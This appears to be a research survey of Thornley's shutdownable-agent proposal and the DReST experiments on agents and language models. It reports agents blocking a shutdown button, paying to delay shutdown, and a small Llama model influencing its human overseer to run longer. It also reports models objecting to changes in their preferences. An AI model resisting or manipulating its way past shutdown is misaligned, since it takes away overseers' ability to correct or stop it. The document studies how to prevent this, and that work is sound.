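A person who cannot rank A against B might still accept a deal that takes a dollar from her if she gets B and gives her an extra billion dollars if she gets A. The reader doubted that an AI agent's preferential gaps could be strong enough to make it refuse a similar deal that also involved interfering with the shutdown button.

Timestep Dominance permits the agent to accept or refuse a loss given one shutdown time in exchange for a gain given another. Under Neutrality+, the agent accepts whenever the gain outweighs the loss on its scales. A useful agent has to make some exchanges of this kind. Choosing Invest, for example, means giving up $1 given early shutdown to gain $2 given late shutdown. Teaching an agent to refuse every such exchange would prevent it from investing, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the button does not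 offer comparable gains.

The reader's remaining worry was that training produces approximate results, whereas the proposal seems to need exact ones. We can estimate how much an error would matter by imagining an agent whose ranking is a blend. It gives weight 1 − δ to the average of its results at the two shutdown times, as under Neutrality+, and weight δ to its ordinary expected total. In the original example, it prefers Leave to Block as long as

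2(1 − δ) + 1.2δ > 1(1 − δ) + 1.8δ

which holds whenever δ is below 62.5%. The agent could be a long way from satisfying Neutrality+ and still leave its button alone.

The margin is much smaller when a longer run is worth more. If the second step is worth 1,000 units instead of 2, and blocking the button still loses the agent 1 unit, Leave beats Block by only 501 to 500 on the equally weighted average but loses by 101 to 900 on the expected total. The agent then leaves the button alone only if δ is below 1/800, or 0.125%. So a small error in training could matter most when the agent has the most to gain by continuing to run.

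Thornley expects POST and its companion conditions to be easier to train accurately than general obedience to human wishes, because they are simpler and do not require the agent to learn what people want. That is a reason to expect smaller errors, but the calculation suggests that designers would also need to know how large the remaining errors were compared with what the agent could gain by resisting shutdown.

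## What experiments show about creating and keeping preferential gaps

The proposal for agents that accept shutdown assumes that designers can train an agent to have preferential gaps. John Wentworth doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning can do this, because it trains an agent with a single reward number, and any two numbers can be ranked. If each trajectory had its own fixed reward, two trajectories might earn equal rewards, but a slight improvement to one would raise its reward above the other's. At best the agent would learn to be indifferent between them, whereas POST requires gaps that remain after any improvement.

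### Paying less for repeated lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, avoid fixed rewards by making the reward depend on the agent's earlier choices. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, and a trajectory length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. The scheme is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or *DReST*. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

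λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose.

(i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its runs equally among the lengths. The multiplier is therefore above 1 for lengths the agent has chosen less often than this and below 1 for lengths it has chosen more often.

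Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The agent earns 1 on its first run. On its second, it earns 0.9^½ (about 0.949) if it repeats the length and 0.9^(−½) (about 1.054) if it switches.

| How the agent chooses | Expected total over two runs |
|---|---|
| Always the long trajectory | 1.949 |
| The long trajectory 80% of the time | 1.982 |
| Each length half the time | 2.001 |

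The agent would earn even more, 2.054, by alternating, but it cannot tell when to switch because every run looks the same and it has no record of earlier ones. Its best option is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy has this form whenever a series contains more than one run.

Dividing by m stops the agent from earning more on long trajectories just because they contain more coins. Collecting a coin worth 3 on a long trajectory earns the same as collecting a coin worth 2 on a short one, if each coin is the best available for its trajectory's length.

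Wentworth's point still holds for a whole series of runs. Each series has a single total reward, so the reward ranks all policies completely, and policies that choose randomly between lengths rank highest. The gap appears only in the agent's choices within a run. Thornley and colleagues define preference by these choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

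### Coins and a button in a gridworld

In the version published in 2025, Thornley and colleagues tested the scheme on simple agents that move around a grid of squares. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run collects the coin worth 3.

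They trained ten agents with DReST and ten *default* agents, which simply earned each coin's value. Each agent had 131,072 runs, in series of 64. Two measures describe the results:

- *Usefulness* is the fraction of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose, averaged over lengths according to how often it chooses them.
- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for a certain choice.

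| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |

All the agents started by moving at random. By the end of training, the default agents nearly always pressed the button, so ordinary training had taught them to choose the longer run. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

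The usefulness measure leaves out part of what the DReST agents give up. In this gridworld, an ideal default agent always collects a coin worth 3, while an ideal DReST agent collects an average of 2.5, yet both score 1 for usefulness. This is a small example of the loss that, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, has no upper limit. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because an agent could maximise its average number of coins only by preferring the longer run.

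Designers of a more capable agent may not know m, the most it could achieve in each length of time. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues trained agents without dividing by m. One length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent picked the length it chose less often about 11% of the time.

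The discount is why some randomness remains despite such unequal rewards. Once the agent has chosen the richer length 22 more times than the other, it earns slightly less for a coin worth 10 than for a coin worth 1, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. A smaller λ would cancel out larger differences in coin value.

This resembles the test that separates gaps from indifference, since a tenfold improvement did not make the choice of length certain. But each coin value had its own newly trained agents, so the experiment shows that the training works with unequal rewards. It does not show whether a trained agent would keep choosing at random if one of its options improved.

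### Neural networks and language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them in situations not included in training. The gridworld experiments used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, with series of 32 runs.

A later version, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt described a task and offered four options: a better and a worse result at the default shutdown time, and a better and a worse result after extra time. In one prompt, the model had to write a policy memo. It could score 7 or 6 by the default time, or 10 or 8 if it requested a longer run. Training used 2,048 prompts, and the 500 test prompts used different kinds of task.

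| System | Training | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Qwen | Before DReST | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Qwen | After DReST | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Llama | Before DReST | 0.944 | 0.709 |
| Llama | After DReST | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 99.5% before DReST training and 48.7% afterwards, when it still almost never chose the worse result for a given length. In the gridworlds, the default agents were more useful than the DReST agents in training but less useful in new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

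The four-option prompts do not fully distinguish preferential gaps from indifference. A model that was indifferent between the best short result and the best long one would choose between them at random and reject the two worse results, as these models did. A prompt offering only the best short result and the worse long one would distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent model would choose the short result, while a model with a gap would still choose at random.

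### From random choice to refusing to pay

An agent that chooses randomly between two lengths might still give something up to make one of them more likely. That would matter outside the training environment, where the agent usually chooses between gambles on when it will be shut down.

Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent would satisfy ILPACS, meaning that it would not give anything up to shift probability among results it has no preference between. They call the argument "somewhat speculative", and the 2025 paper does not test it.

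*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests it with 500 further prompts. In one, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It can spend time making a later shutdown more likely, but doing so lowers the quality of the speech.

| | Leave the chances alone | Change them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown comes early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 9 | 8 |
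| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

As with Leave and Block, a model that maximised its expected score would change the chances, while Thornley's Neutrality, the principle about gambles, requires it to leave them alone. The models had been trained only on choices between lengths that were certain, so the prompts test whether the training carries over to gambles.

| Model | Average probability of changing the chances | Prompts on which changing them was the likelier answer |
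|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 22.7% | 0.0% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that training for random choice also discourages giving something up to influence shutdown. The training did more than make answers random, which would have moved both averages towards 50%. Qwen's average fell from above 50% to well below it, and Llama's started below 50% and fell further.

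The remaining probabilities are still large for a safeguard, since neutrality requires a model to refuse every time. An agent with a 29.7% chance of interfering at each opportunity would have only about a 17% chance of never interfering across five independent opportunities. Always choosing the more likely answer would nearly eliminate the problem on these prompts, but it would also make the agent's choice of length predictable whenever its probabilities were not exactly even.

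Three sets of control prompts help show what the models had learned. Qwen tended to change the shutdown probabilities when doing so raised its score at each shutdown time, was close to even when it made no difference, and tended not to when it lowered the score. Llama tended not to change them even when doing so left its score the same or raised it. Llama may have partly learned to avoid options that mention influencing shutdown, which is different from learning not to accept a lower score in order to influence it.

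In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to obtain a longer run. DReST reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. On its own, this result is weak evidence of refusal, because a model choosing at random would also influence the overseer about half the time.

In all the language-model tests, the models chose between written descriptions of shutdown and costs, so the results don't establish what an agent would do during a long task if it could actually delay its shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists more complex agents and environments as future work.

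### Measuring completeness in language models

Other research suggests that language models acquire fairly complete preferences without anyone intending it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models from 2024 or earlier to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently across different wordings. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%.

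Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, so their experiment can't establish that more capable models generally have more complete preferences. The prompts allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and an agent with a gap can answer decisively if it has a habit for breaking ties, such as keeping what it already has. If more capable models do generally have more complete preferences, designers who want gaps may be working against a trend.

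They also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. The fit improved as models grew larger.

An agent can have some preferential gaps even if the formula fits its choices well. In the two-career example, suppose A+ and A have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 0.3, while B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 10. The formula predicts that the agent will choose A+ over A 99% of the time, but will choose A+ over B, and B over A, only about 52% of the time. This is nearly the pattern of a gap, though the average utilities rank all three options. The formula could not reproduce POST this way, because a spread large enough to split choices evenly between short and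 long trajectories would also make choices among the short trajectories random.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow a neutral answer. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split and improves the fit of their utility functions.

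In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000. It reliably took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Someone with a preferential gap between the car and $3,000 might do the same, since a large enough improvement usually produces a preference. Offering $3,050 would be a better test, because GPT-4o should reliably take the money if it was indifferent at $3,000.

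*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. A model fails its completeness test if the model's choice depends on the order of the options, or if it answers that they are "incomparable". A model that always says "A" therefore fails, while Mazeika and colleagues would record it as indifferent and so as having complete preferences.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), a study of investment choices by twelve models, uses a third definition of completeness. Its completeness score is the probability that a model picks one of the options on the menu instead of writing something else, so a model that chose randomly between A and B every time would get a perfect score.

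Their other results are more relevant to preferential gaps. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, but a model could favour an option more or less strongly when the option was moved to another place on the menu, or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than one already there. These effects changed the models' choices mainly when two options were nearly even, which is also where a small gap would appear. An experimenter looking for gaps therefore has to distinguish gaps from these effects.

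*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also found that ten Llama models generally had transitive preferences, with violations only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. Transitivity is compatible with preferential gaps, so neither result shows that a model has ranked every pair of options.

Another way to look for a stable ranking is to elicit it by different methods and compare the results. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compares the gamble a model chooses with the gamble it values more highly. The polluted-beach experiment made a similar comparison with people. Models that answer at random will produce some reversals, so reversals count against a single ranking only if they are more common than random answering would explain.

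Some models also fill gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models incomplete preferences and asked questions that those preferences did not settle. In one set of tests, the models assumed a lexicographic ordering for almost every unranked pair without saying so. A model could make this mistake about a user's preferences whether or not its own were complete, but the mistake would still matter in an assistant acting for someone who is undecided.

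### What training might do to a gap later

Training can push a system's preferences toward gaps or away from them. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. DReST made models choose randomly between lengths that they had previously ranked. The forced comparisons that Benavoli and colleagues criticise might instead train a model to rank options where people have a gap, since every pair in the training data has a winner.

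These experiments do not measure how long a trained preferential gap would last. One test would be to train a model with DReST, continue training it with ordinary rewards for long tasks, and then measure its choices between lengths again. If longer runs earned more reward, the default agents' results suggest that the extra training would lead the model to favour longer runs. Using DReST throughout might prevent this.

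The DReST tests don't show whether an agent would complete its own preferences, because none of them let a model rewrite its preferences, choose its further training or bind itself to a contract. A model's refusal to give something up to influence when it is shut down is not evidence that it would also refuse to fill its preferential gaps, because these are different actions.

Mazeika and colleagues come closer to studying self-modification, but they only asked models about it. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and compared the model's ratings of these futures with the strength of the original preference. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their stronger preferences. That fits Thornley's expectation that agents will try to keep their strict preferences. However, the models could not make or prevent any change. Reversal also overturns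 a strict preference, while completing a gap need not, so a model might object strongly to reversal and have no objection to completion.
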